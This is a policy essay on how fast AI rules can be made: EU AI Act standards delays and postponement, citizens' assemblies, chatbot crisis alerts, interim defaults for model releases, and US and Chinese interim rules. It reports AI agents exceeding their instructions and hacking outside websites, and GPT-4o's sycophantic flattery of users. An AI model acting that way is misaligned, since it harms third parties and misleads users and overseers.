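On 30 September 2025, the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's work stopped the committee from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. At a meeting on 14–16 October, they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an "exceptional package of measures", meant to make the standards available by the end of 2026.

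As one measure, the boards asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to take over and finish six of the most delayed drafts. The larger working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments".

The other measure in the October decision lets CEN and CENELEC publish a draft straight after a positive public enquiry, without a second vote. Normally, national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft during the enquiry, the drafters revise it, and the national bodies vote again on the revised version. Under the new measure, comments from the enquiry are held over for the next edition, which the committee is to start preparing immediately after publication.

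Some members of the working groups objected. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), for which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) provides the secretariat, reports their "concerns" without specifying them. It adds that the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to take them into account. The most obvious risk was to consensus. A consumer group might find a real flaw during the enquiry and still see the text published uncorrected. Unless the Commission caught the flaw, companies could then rely on that text as proof of compliance.

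CEN-CENELEC called the measures temporary and stressed that the enquiry remained open to everyone. It did, but a comment in the enquiry could now achieve less. Schmidt counts both openness and efficiency as parts of throughput legitimacy, and the boards gave up some openness to gain efficiency. That trade is easier to defend if the committee revises the first edition soon. If the second edition takes years, companies will have built their systems around the first and will have good reason to oppose changes.

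### Who writes the standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying, had complained to the Ombudsman about the committee in July 2025, before the boards took these shortcuts. It argued that harmonised standards have legal effects and bear on fundamental rights, yet the public cannot find out who employs the people writing them. It described the work as "dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

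The Commission considered it reasonable for companies to participate actively, because they have the technical expertise to turn legal requirements into specifications and are the main users of those specifications. It also cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public bodies, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. But the Commission held no official figures of its own, and outsiders cannot check either the claim that industry dominated the committee or the Commission's reply, because the membership list does not show the experts' employers.

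The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways the Commission could press the standards bodies to be more open.

Slow procedures also hurt the groups that openness is meant to help. The Commission acknowledged that long procedures, and the expense of attending them, are among the main obstacles for organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. ETUC receives on average about €366,000 a year in EU operating grants for all its standards work, including AI. A large technology company can pay engineers to attend meetings for three years. A shorter procedure could therefore be fairer if it required fewer meetings without reducing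 participants' power to change the text.

### What had been published by December 2026?

Only one standard requested for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, is confirmed as published by early December 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission had cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Other standards may follow soon, since the boards' target was the end of the year.

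EN 18286 covers one article of the AI Act, though CEN-CENELEC announced that it "changes everything". It sets out how a company should organise itself, including how to document its work and control its systems over their lifetime. Companies still need the standards on risk management, accuracy, human oversight, cybersecurity, data quality and bias to know what the systems themselves must achieve. In November 2025 the experts on data quality and bias still hoped to have a working draft by December.

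EN 18286 was late for the Act but quick for a European standard, taking 3.4 years from the Commission's first request to citation, compared with an average of 6.1 years. It also came out ahead of schedule. In December 2025, the catalogue entry for the draft, CEN's *prEN 18286*, listed a planned publication date of 31 January 2027.

The October shortcuts may have contributed little to this progress. The working group had agreed the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began, and the enquiry ran from 30 October to 22 January. CEN's later catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, records the "closure of vote" for formal approval on 11 June 2026, which suggests the standard went through the final vote after all. The six most delayed drafts will be a better test of the shortcuts.

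EN 18286 took exactly a year to go from the working group's agreement to legal effect. At that pace, a standard whose text experts agree on in early December 2026 would take effect in early December 2027, just as the first postponed duties begin.

### Should duties wait for the standards?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the high-risk duties would begin after the Commission decided that harmonised standards and other compliance tools were available. The duties would start six months after that decision for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 12 months after it for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts. If no decision came in time, they would start anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August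 2028 respectively.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected the condition and turned the two backstops into fixed dates. Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The law gave stand-alone systems 16 more months and AI in products another year.

The table applies both designs to three possible dates for the Commission's decision.

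| Commission confirms that the tools are ready | Conditional start: stand-alone systems | Conditional start: AI in products | Fixed start (both types) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| After 2 August 2027, or never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

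The Commission's proposal could have started the duties sooner than the law that replaced it, and could never have started them later. An earlier start would have benefited people whom an algorithm turns down for a job, but the gain would probably have been small. To bring forward the duties for stand-alone systems, the Commission had to confirm readiness before 2 June 2027. If the remaining standards had moved at the pace of EN 18286, the experts would have needed to agree the texts by June 2026, and some were far from that. The Commission might have accepted guidance as enough, but companies would then have faced the duties without the standards they had been waiting for.

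Under the proposal, the Commission would have formally decided the start date, but the timing of its decision would have depended on committees of private organisations. Many of the experts on those committees work for companies that the duties will bind, so every month they took could have postponed their employers' obligations, up to the backstop date. Nobody has shown that anyone stalled, and the secretariat's reasons are enough to explain the delay. Even so, a law should avoid rewarding the people who write its technical detail for being slow.

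Fixed dates instead give companies a reason to help finish the standards, because if the standards are late again, the duties will begin anyway and companies will lack the easiest way to prove compliance. Companies can also plan more easily for a date known 16 months ahead than for one announced with six months' notice.

The incentive works only if companies believe the dates will hold. The original start date of 2 August 2026 was also fixed, but legislators postponed it. The recitals (the explanatory part) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute this to delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities, which had made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". After one postponement, companies may reasonably expect another. If the remaining standards took the average 6.1 years from the first request, they would arrive in mid-2029,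 after both new dates. The recitals call on the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time", but no other body has to act if it doesn't.

Civil society groups also seem worried about enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that they were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act. Their concern is understandable, because the delay leaves the public with less protection. The high-risk duties will not apply to biometric, hiring and education systems, among others, until December 2027, although existing laws on matters such as discrimination and data protection still cover them.

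For some companies the benefit lasts beyond the start date. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties begin can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore reach new customers for years. The exemption is less valuable for software that developers often update, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements. It is difficult to decide how large a change must be to count as significant.

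### Why did the ban on intimate images move faster?

The same law bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission's proposal contained no such ban. The Council and Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026, and the Council adopted the final text less than four months later, a little over seven months after the proposal. The ban applies from December 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

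Legislators passed the ban on "nudification" apps quickly because it was attached to the postponement, which they needed to pass before 2 August. They also agreed on it easily, because the apps had spread widely, their victims were identifiable, and few people would defend the apps in public. The recitals refer to an "urgent need" for a ban. EU criminal law already covered much of the conduct, so the negotiators did not have to decide from scratch whether it was wrong.

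The form of the rule also helped, because the ban names an outcome and leaves the technical means to companies. A provider breaks it by selling a system designed to produce such images, or one that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards when the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The recitals suggest filters, training a model to refuse and detecting abuse. They also tie adequacy partly to the state of the art, so if filters improve next year, companies will have to improve their safeguards without any change to the law.

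The negotiators still had to define the outcome carefully, excluding cartoons, consensual images and medical uses, and separating a provider's responsibility from that of a user who deliberately bypasses its safeguards. But these are questions about consent and harm, which politicians can settle without knowing how an image generator works.

A company checking whether its filter is "adequate" has no harmonised standard to consult, and neither does a company with a high-risk system. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties because of that uncertainty but accepted it for the ban. This difference is partly justified, because a provider can test whether its system will undress a person in a photograph, and most people would agree on what counts as failure. No comparable test shows that a hiring tool is accurate and fair enough, and the high-risk duties cover many such qualities across very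 different products. Political will also mattered. The Commission had known since at least April 2025 that the standards would be late, and it could have written common specifications for the most urgent high-risk duties.

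## Which decisions can be settled slowly in advance?

The ban on non-consensual sexual images and the high-risk duties came out of the same negotiations, but only the duties had to wait for technical standards. Decisions about one product can also stay valid for very different lengths of time. People who agree that a chatbot should not encourage suicide will probably still agree after dozens of updates, but somebody has to check each new version. A government could therefore settle the lasting questions slowly in advance and leave the short-lived ones to faster bodies.

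### Four kinds of decision

Decisions about values and acceptable risk last longest because they depend mainly on what people want. Thresholds and test methods become outdated sooner, since a new model may pass every item on a test or fail in a way the test does not cover. A judgment on a particular model holds only until its next major update, which came about every ten weeks for GPT-4o. An incident may require a response within hours.

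A slow decision about values can apply to many releases. If an assembly's decision stood for five years, it would cover about 26 major updates at GPT-4o's pace, and a durable premise would probably still hold after all of them. A year of meetings is reasonable for a decision that lasts that long, provided testers can check each update against it.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, argues more broadly for patience. It calls the belief that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking "deeply intuitive, widely held, and often wrong". Dividing decisions by how long they last is a more modest idea, since it accepts that some decisions cannot wait.

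### What should an assembly decide?

In the August blog post *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that assemblies work before and after an emergency but not during it. Beforehand, members would state what society values and how much risk it will bear, and set limits on what officials may do in an emergency. Afterwards, they would review whether officials had acted legitimately. They would not diagnose the incident, because that takes quick work by specialists and sharing the technical details with an assembly could be dangerous.

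Setting limits in advance is the most useful part of the proposal, because it lets officials act at once without giving them unlimited power. Xiyue does not draft any limits. For AI, the limits would probably have to define an emergency, name who can declare one, and list which measures are allowed and for how long. For example, an assembly might let a regulator order a developer to restore an earlier version, but forbid it from searching everyone's private conversations for victims. Members can decide both points without knowing what will go wrong.

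Such limits must leave room for emergencies that nobody imagined, and the more room they leave, the less they restrain officials. A later review can partly make up for this. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o although some testers felt uneasy about it. An assembly could have judged months later whether that was a reasonable risk to take with hundreds of millions of users, without working out which reward signal was at fault. But it would have needed the company's internal records, and its members would have had to avoid judging with hindsight.

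Xiyue's main example, the French climate convention, only partly fits the proposal. Its members started from an emissions target and worked out policies to meet it, so they chose means as well as values. That suggests citizens can do more technical work than the proposal allows, if they have months to learn. Xiyue also writes little about test methods or routine checks on new versions, which make up most of the decisions about AI models.

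### A chatbot and a user in distress

*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Therapists can often break confidentiality when a life is in danger. Whether a chatbot should do the same is a hard question, since some people may confide in it because it will tell nobody.

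The table applies the four kinds of decision to this case. The intervals are illustrative.

| Kind of decision | What needs deciding | Who could decide | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and acceptable risk | When may a chatbot alert someone else, and how many needless alerts are tolerable? | Citizens' assembly | Every five years, or when a new capability raises a new question |
| Thresholds and test methods | Which signs count as danger, and how should testers measure errors? | Specialist body including clinicians and engineers | Every year |
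| Judgment on a model | Does this version notice danger and point people to help? | Independent testers | Before each release |
| Response to an incident | Is this user in danger now? Should the developer withdraw a faulty version? | Trained reviewers for the user, and the developer or regulator for the version | Within hours or days |

Some US states have already settled part of the values question. *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a tally on an app maker's website, lists 12 laws in 11 states that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer users in crisis to help. None was in force 18 months earlier. Legislatures could move quickly because few people object to such referrals, and the requirement to refer should last because it does not depend on any particular model.

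Alerting a third party is more contentious, and OpenAI has made that choice itself. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, a trained person reviews every alert before it goes out, and the company aims to complete the review in under an hour. Leaving the choice to users protects their privacy, but it does nothing for someone who names no contact. An assembly might want a different rule for children, and *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* mentions notifications to parents.

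OpenAI took advice from clinicians and from a council of experts it had appointed. It wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the council would advise but that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make". Clinicians are the right people to ask how to recognise danger, but they have no special authority on how much privacy an adult should give up for safety, which is the part an assembly could decide.

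The specialists' work changes more often. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes a five-step process that starts by mapping possible harms. The company then measures them through tests, real conversations and user research, and validates its approach. In a separate update, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of distress, because a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different after them. A specialist body could add such cases to its tests without reconvening an assembly.

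Each version then needs its own check. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that after an October 2025 update, GPT-5 gave about 65% to 80% fewer responses that broke the safety guidelines, based on OpenAI's own categories and expert review. OpenAI also wrote the guidelines, so the figure doesn't measure whether they were the right ones. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help. Testers could look for that failure before every release, because the duty to refer is already clear.

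### Can values be separated from facts?

An illustrative calculation shows how an assembly and a specialist body could share one decision. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves real danger, and that a developer can set its detector in two ways. For every million conversations, the results would be:

| Setting | People in danger found | People in danger missed | Needless alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
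| Sensitive: finds 90% of real cases, wrongly flags 1% of others | 900 | 100 | 9,990 |
| Cautious: finds 70% of real cases, wrongly flags 0.1% of others | 700 | 300 | 999 |

The sensitive setting finds 200 more people but sends 8,991 more needless alerts, or about 45 for each extra person. Engineers can calculate that ratio, but they can't tell from it whether the trade is worth making. If an assembly had accepted up to 20 more needless alerts for each extra person found, the engineers would have to choose the cautious setting. They could apply the same limit to the new figures when a better detector became available.

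The limit of 20 still depends on a factual assumption about how much harm a needless alert does. Members may have pictured an embarrassing phone call. If alerts turned out to make people stop confiding in chatbots altogether, each needless one would do more harm than members had assumed. An assembly should therefore publish its assumptions along with its limit, so that the specialists know when to consult it again.

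American air pollution law shows what can happen when nobody sets such a limit. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. In *Science and Policy in Setting National Ambient Air Quality Standards*, McGarity (2015) argues that science and policy became hard to separate partly because Congress was vague about how much protection it expected. Scientists can estimate how many deaths a stricter limit would prevent, but most pollutants have no completely safe level above zero, so someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

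The EPA's latest limit on fine particles, or soot, went through this process. Jones (2026) reports in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* that the agency's scientific advisers unanimously found the old limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre inadequate. A majority favoured a new limit between 8 and 10, while a minority favoured one between 10 and 11. The EPA chose 9. The advisers may have read uncertain evidence differently, but their preferences also depended on how much risk they thought people should bear.

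In *Shifting Sands*, Coglianese and Marchant argue that the EPA has misused science to justify choices of this kind. In a shorter version, they write that the agency presented its policy judgments "under the guise of scientific objectivity" and so escaped accountability for them. A specialist AI body could do the same if an assembly gave it only a vague principle. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, the model should respond "safely and empathetically" to possible signs of delusion or mania. People could agree on that wording and still disagree about how to handle almost every difficult conversation. An assembly would leave less to the specialists if it also set numerical limits or decided a few dozen hard cases.

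Whoever drafts the final text can also decide how much a principle covers. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. A sound principle on suicidal users does not protect people whose chatbot is exempt. An assembly should therefore say which users and products a principle should cover, even if lawyers write the clause.

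### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore divides the work by how much time is available, and asks much the same questions at every stage: what AI is for, what it should never do and who should govern it. In her first tier, the big chatbots would consult people all over the world and, within months, produce a short interim draft stating what a large share of people want and where regions disagree. In the second, people would discuss these questions live online, helped by AI facilitators, and could correct or replace the draft. In the third, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

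No court could enforce the resulting text. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades because governments and campaigners kept citing it. A text like this belongs with the longest-lasting decisions, but a specialist body would still have to turn it into tests.

The plan is attractive because the public would have said something even if AI developed faster than expected. Landemore concedes that a draft based on an unrepresentative set of users would have limited legitimacy. She also worries that if a single model wrote it, nobody outside the company would have an independent record of how people's views became the text. Having several models argue over the draft would leave a record of rejected positions, but the same few companies would control the models.

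She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. In the United States, that took 133 years, from the writing of the Constitution in 1787 to the national guarantee of women's right to vote in 1920.

An interim AI text could also be hard to replace. Companies might train models on it, and people in the later tiers would start from its headings and argue about its wording. They could easily miss a topic the draft had left out, such as the Kolkata teachers' worry that every school would use the same tool. Organisers could reduce this risk by asking some groups to work without the draft and comparing their topics with the draft's. In Landemore's favour, company documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec already set the agenda, and a rough public draft would at least compete with them.

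### Does scheduled revision happen?

Even a careful assembly cannot answer questions that nobody has thought to ask. For example, it hardly mattered whether a chatbot should alert a user's relative until chatbots could contact people outside the conversation. Long-lasting decisions therefore need a way to be reopened, and American regulators have tried several.

McCray, Oye and Petersen looked for rules that agencies revise by design (*Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, 2010). A programme qualified if it committed in advance to reconsidering its rule and gathered new evidence for that review. They eliminated more than half of the 32 reported US initiatives because they could not confirm that these had gone ahead and changed rules in substance. Six of the eliminated initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other programmes changed rules without gathering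 evidence, or gathered evidence without changing rules. Only five qualified, covering air pollution, aviation safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal feed.

Supporters want to use the approach much more widely. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report* (2018) discusses it for autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine, and *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends it as the default for new technologies, including AI. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires yearly reviews of its lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, and reviews of much of the rest every four years. The record of five successes out of 32 is a reason to doubt that setting review dates is enough.

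Air pollution is the best of the five cases. Congress required a review of each main standard every five years and funded research on particles, timed to inform the reviews. The EPA first regulated all airborne particles together. As studies showed that smaller ones did more harm, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. It then cut the annual limit for the smallest particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2013 and to 9 in 2024. The division worked as it is supposed to, because specialists changed both the measure and the limit while the goal of protecting health stayed the same.

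But the EPA has not kept to the timetable. McCray and colleagues found that it began several reviews only after lawsuits, although they thought a longer cycle might be adequate. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank critical of regulation, examined more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines and found that the agency had missed 84% of them, by 4.3 years on average. In 2018 the EPA tried to speed up its reviews and also disbanded a specialist scientific panel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020). This saved time but weakened the assessment of evidence that the reviews were meant to provide.

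A change of government can undermine the system further. *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (Daly, 2026) describes how the EPA asked a court to strike down its own 2024 soot limit and three judges unanimously refused. A month later, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules* (Silva, 2026) reported that the agency had until early 2027, about three years after setting the limit, to identify the areas that exceed it. Review deadlines also lose force when the groups that could enforce them expect to dislike the results. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) notes that the EPA is late with several five-year reviews and that environmental groups, which would usually sue, have not done so for this reason.

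Independent scientists revised the recommended intakes of vitamins and other nutrients about every five years until a federal agency stopped providing core funding in 1995. Since then, each review has depended on finding sponsors. An AI standards body that had to raise money for every revision would probably fall behind much sooner, because models change faster than nutritional needs.

All five programmes separated the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. OpenAI separates these roles less. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, clinicians from its network both help shape the model's behaviour and test its responses. They may do both jobs well, but people who helped design a response are not the best judges of whether it works.

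The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident when it happens, rather than waiting for a scheduled date, and it also studies near misses. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft in 1974, Congress made the board independent of the department that includes the aviation regulator. The regulator's staff can help with an investigation but take no part in deciding the probable cause. The board has made more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80% of them.

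A similar team for AI could do the diagnosis that Xiyue wants to keep away from assemblies. It would also be among the first to learn when an incident raised a question of values that no assembly had considered. It could pass that question to a standing panel, which might report in about ten weeks, instead of waiting for the next five-year review.

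## What should apply until deliberation finishes?

Suppose a standing panel spends ten weeks deciding whether a chatbot may alert a user's relatives without permission. During those weeks the chatbot either sends these alerts or doesn't, so some rule applies even if nobody has chosen one. An interim default is the rule that applies until a slower process decides. If legislators do nothing, the default is usually that the developer decides.

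### Three interim defaults

Under the loosest default, developers may release new versions while deliberation continues. Most chatbots reach the American public this way. Users get the improvements immediately, along with any faults, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

Under the strictest interim rule, a release waits for the decision. Drug companies already follow such a rule, since they cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. The public avoids the risk but also goes without a product that might have helped.

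A third default lets people keep using the last version that a regulator or independent tester accepted until deliberation on the new one finishes. Users then miss only the new version's improvements. OpenAI did something similar when it restored the previous GPT-4o, although nobody outside the company had formally accepted that version. This default cannot work for a new kind of product, which has no earlier version. It can also leave a known security flaw in use, so it needs an exception for urgent repairs.

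The default affects who wants deliberation to finish. If developers can release a model before it finishes, they lose nothing when a committee is slow. If they have to wait, they have a strong reason to supply evidence and answer questions quickly, but anyone who opposes the product, including a competitor, gains from delay. A developer may also choose to hold back a version, though it can change its mind at any time.

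### General law in the meantime

Whichever default a government picks, general laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection apply to a model from the day of its release. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not need an AI statute to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices.

The FTC used that power in 2026, after AI companies disclosed that some of their agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported the agency's confirmation of the investigation on 30 September. Technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House one day earlier, according to Ruberry (2026) in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI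 and Anthropic by mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), which dates the start of the investigation to the summer. Each subpoena ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

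The FTC could start within months because Congress had settled the principle long ago. But its investigators step in after something has gone wrong, and they have to fit the facts into old categories. If an agent breaks into a stranger's website, the victim may never have bought anything from the developer, so it is not obvious that the developer has deceived a consumer or treated one unfairly. Other developers also can't learn from an open investigation what they may release next month.

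General law can still influence a release beforehand. Curi reported that Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to hold back a risky version, but that reason is weaker if the harm would cost more than the company owns, or if victims could not trace it to the company. Companies may also disclose fewer incidents if disclosure brings subpoenas.

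### When is waiting better?

A simple test compares the two sides for each month of deliberation. Waiting is better when:

chance of harm per month × size of the harm > benefit forgone per month

Suppose a new model would bring the public $20 million of benefit a month but might cause a $5 billion loss. (All the figures are invented.) If the chance of that loss is 0.1% a month, the expected loss is $5 million a month, and release is better by $15 million a month. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $50 million a month, and waiting is better by $30 million a month. At 0.4%, the expected loss equals the benefit. Over an 18-month process, release is better by $270 million in the first case, and waiting is better by $540 million in the second.

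Unfortunately, the answer changes within a range of risk that nobody can measure well. Even at a risk of 1% a month, there is an 83% chance that 18 months will pass without the disaster (0.99^18). A quiet 18 months is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. The developer usually has the best information about the risk, but it also earns money from the release, so a regulator should not rely on its estimate alone.

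The third default, keeping the last accepted version in use, forgoes only $4 million a month if that version already provides $16 million of the $20 million monthly benefit. Holding back the new version is then better even at a 0.1% risk, provided the old version does not carry the same risk. If a competitor already sells a similar model, waiting forgoes less benefit but also prevents less harm.

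The test treats a dollar lost by one person as equal to a dollar gained by another, though the users who enjoy a product may not be the people it hurts. An assembly could, for instance, decide in advance to count harm to bystanders double. At that weight, the release in the example should wait if the monthly risk to bystanders is above 0.2%.

### Irreversible harm and the value of learning

Waiting is worth more when somebody uses the time to find out how large the risk is. Suppose the monthly risk seems equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. Release would then either gain $15 million a month or lose $30 million, for an average loss of $7.5 million a month. Suppose also that a month of outside testing, before or after release, would reveal the true risk. The table gives the expected result of three choices over 18 months, compared with never releasing.

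| Choice | First month | Next 17 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a month, then release only if the risk is low | $0 | +$127.5 million | +$127.5 million |
| Release at once, withdraw if the risk is high | −$7.5 million | +$127.5 million | +$120 million |
| Release at once, with no way to withdraw | −$7.5 million | −$127.5 million | −$135 million |

Releasing a month early costs $7.5 million if the developer can withdraw the model, but $262.5 million if it cannot. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open "option value". A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it cannot recall a model whose files people have downloaded. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for downloadable models, even when the two kinds are equally capable.

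In this example, waiting the full 18 months gains nothing if nobody runs the tests. That is still better than an irreversible release, but it gives up the $127.5 million that a month of testing would have made possible. A regulator that makes a developer wait should therefore say what it expects to learn, and from whom.

Sometimes people can learn about a product only by using it. Releasing it to 1% of users reduces the benefit and many kinds of harm in the same proportion, but lets the developer gather information while putting far fewer people at risk. This works less well when a single user could do great damage. A small release can also miss subtle faults, as OpenAI's small trial of its April 2025 update did.

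The risk of irreversible harm is not always a reason to wait. If a chatbot tells a mother about her adult son's suicidal thoughts, she can't unlearn them, but if it stays silent, he may die. Because both choices risk irreversible harm, the panel's members would have to compare the two harms directly, and somebody still has to choose the default until they report.

### American rules that take effect before consultation

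American agencies can put a rule into force first and consult the public afterwards. An agency may skip the usual proposal and comment period if it finds for "good cause" that these steps are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It can then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The agency typically promises to answer significant comments in a later final rule.

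Four federal agencies did this in July 2021 to protect patients from surprise medical bills. A new law on such bills was due to take effect in January 2022. The agencies acknowledged that they might have finished an ordinary consultation by then, but said that waiting for it would have left insurers and others too little time to prepare. They also argued that patients who feared a surprise bill might put off care they needed.

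Seidenfeld (2024) argues that skipping the comment stage avoids delay but makes the resulting rule less likely to serve the public interest.

A GAO audit published in August 2026 covers "major" rules, those with the largest economic effects. Between January 2013 and January 2025, agencies issued 116 major interim final rules without a prior proposal, about a tenth of all major rules. They cited good cause for 82 of them, and for most of the others relied on separate exceptions or on statutes that required them to skip consultation. Use of this and a similar fast procedure peaked at 45 major rules in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. It fell to 24 in 2021 and, from 2023, was back near its earlier level of three to ten a year.

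Agencies also skip consultation on many other kinds of rule. By a wider count in GAO's 2012 report, between 2003 and 2010 they issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without a proposal.

Because of the hurry, only a third of the interim rules that responded to the pandemic included any information about their economic effects, compared with 93% of the interim rules from before it.

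Agencies asked for comments on all but one of the 116 rules, and the public commented on 109, in one case more than 120,000 times. But agencies had not issued a later final version of 64 of the rules, which is where they would normally reply, so at least 57 rules received comments that no final rule has answered. GAO could not tell whether the agencies had considered those comments. When agencies did issue a final rule, they showed that they had considered the comments in 49 of 52 cases. The 2012 report, citing the courts, warned that the chance to comment is "meaningless unless the agency responds".

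Some of the 64 rules no longer restrict anyone. Thirty of the 116 governed a pandemic loan scheme that closed in 2021, and agencies may still finalise some of the recent ones. The figure is better evidence that agencies neglect the second half of the procedure than that emergency rules last indefinitely.

Frequent model releases alone would probably not count as good cause, since an agency could then skip consultation on every AI rule. Courts also examine claims of good cause. A specific danger in a model already in use would make a better case. Congress could also authorise interim AI rules directly, as it did for the loan scheme.

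Agencies can also use the good cause exception to remove safeguards as quickly as they add them. In April 2025, a presidential memorandum directed agencies to repeal certain regulations without consultation wherever the exception allowed it.

### China's interim measures on generative AI

China used a temporary rule to regulate generative AI while it worked on a full law. Its internet regulator published draft measures in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other regulators on 10 July, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023). The measures came into force on 15 August, about four months after the draft. Regulators revised the text significantly in that time, as DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) notes. The median major American rule in the Cato Institute's sample took more than three times as long.

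The measures are officially titled "interim", but they have no expiry date and still apply more than three years later. They require a provider to file its service with the regulator if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By the end of October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 955 applications run on a model that has already completed filing and register with local regulators instead. Providers must show users which filed or registered service an application relies on.

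China has made much slower progress on the full law. The government announced work on it in 2023, and the national legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 plans. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reports that no official draft has appeared. On 4 November 2026, Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* reported that the government intended to speed up the work but that China still had no national law dedicated to AI.

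Chinese regulators have added another interim rule, for AI services that imitate human interaction. They opened a consultation on 27 December 2025, and the rule took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures*. Interim rules have become China's usual way of regulating new AI products.

This gives China a working rule that it can revise or extend in months. The disadvantage is that regulators still make the main decisions, and they consult briefly and choose which comments to accept. A slower process could have given other people a say, but it has not yet produced a text.

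### Interim certificates for encryption products

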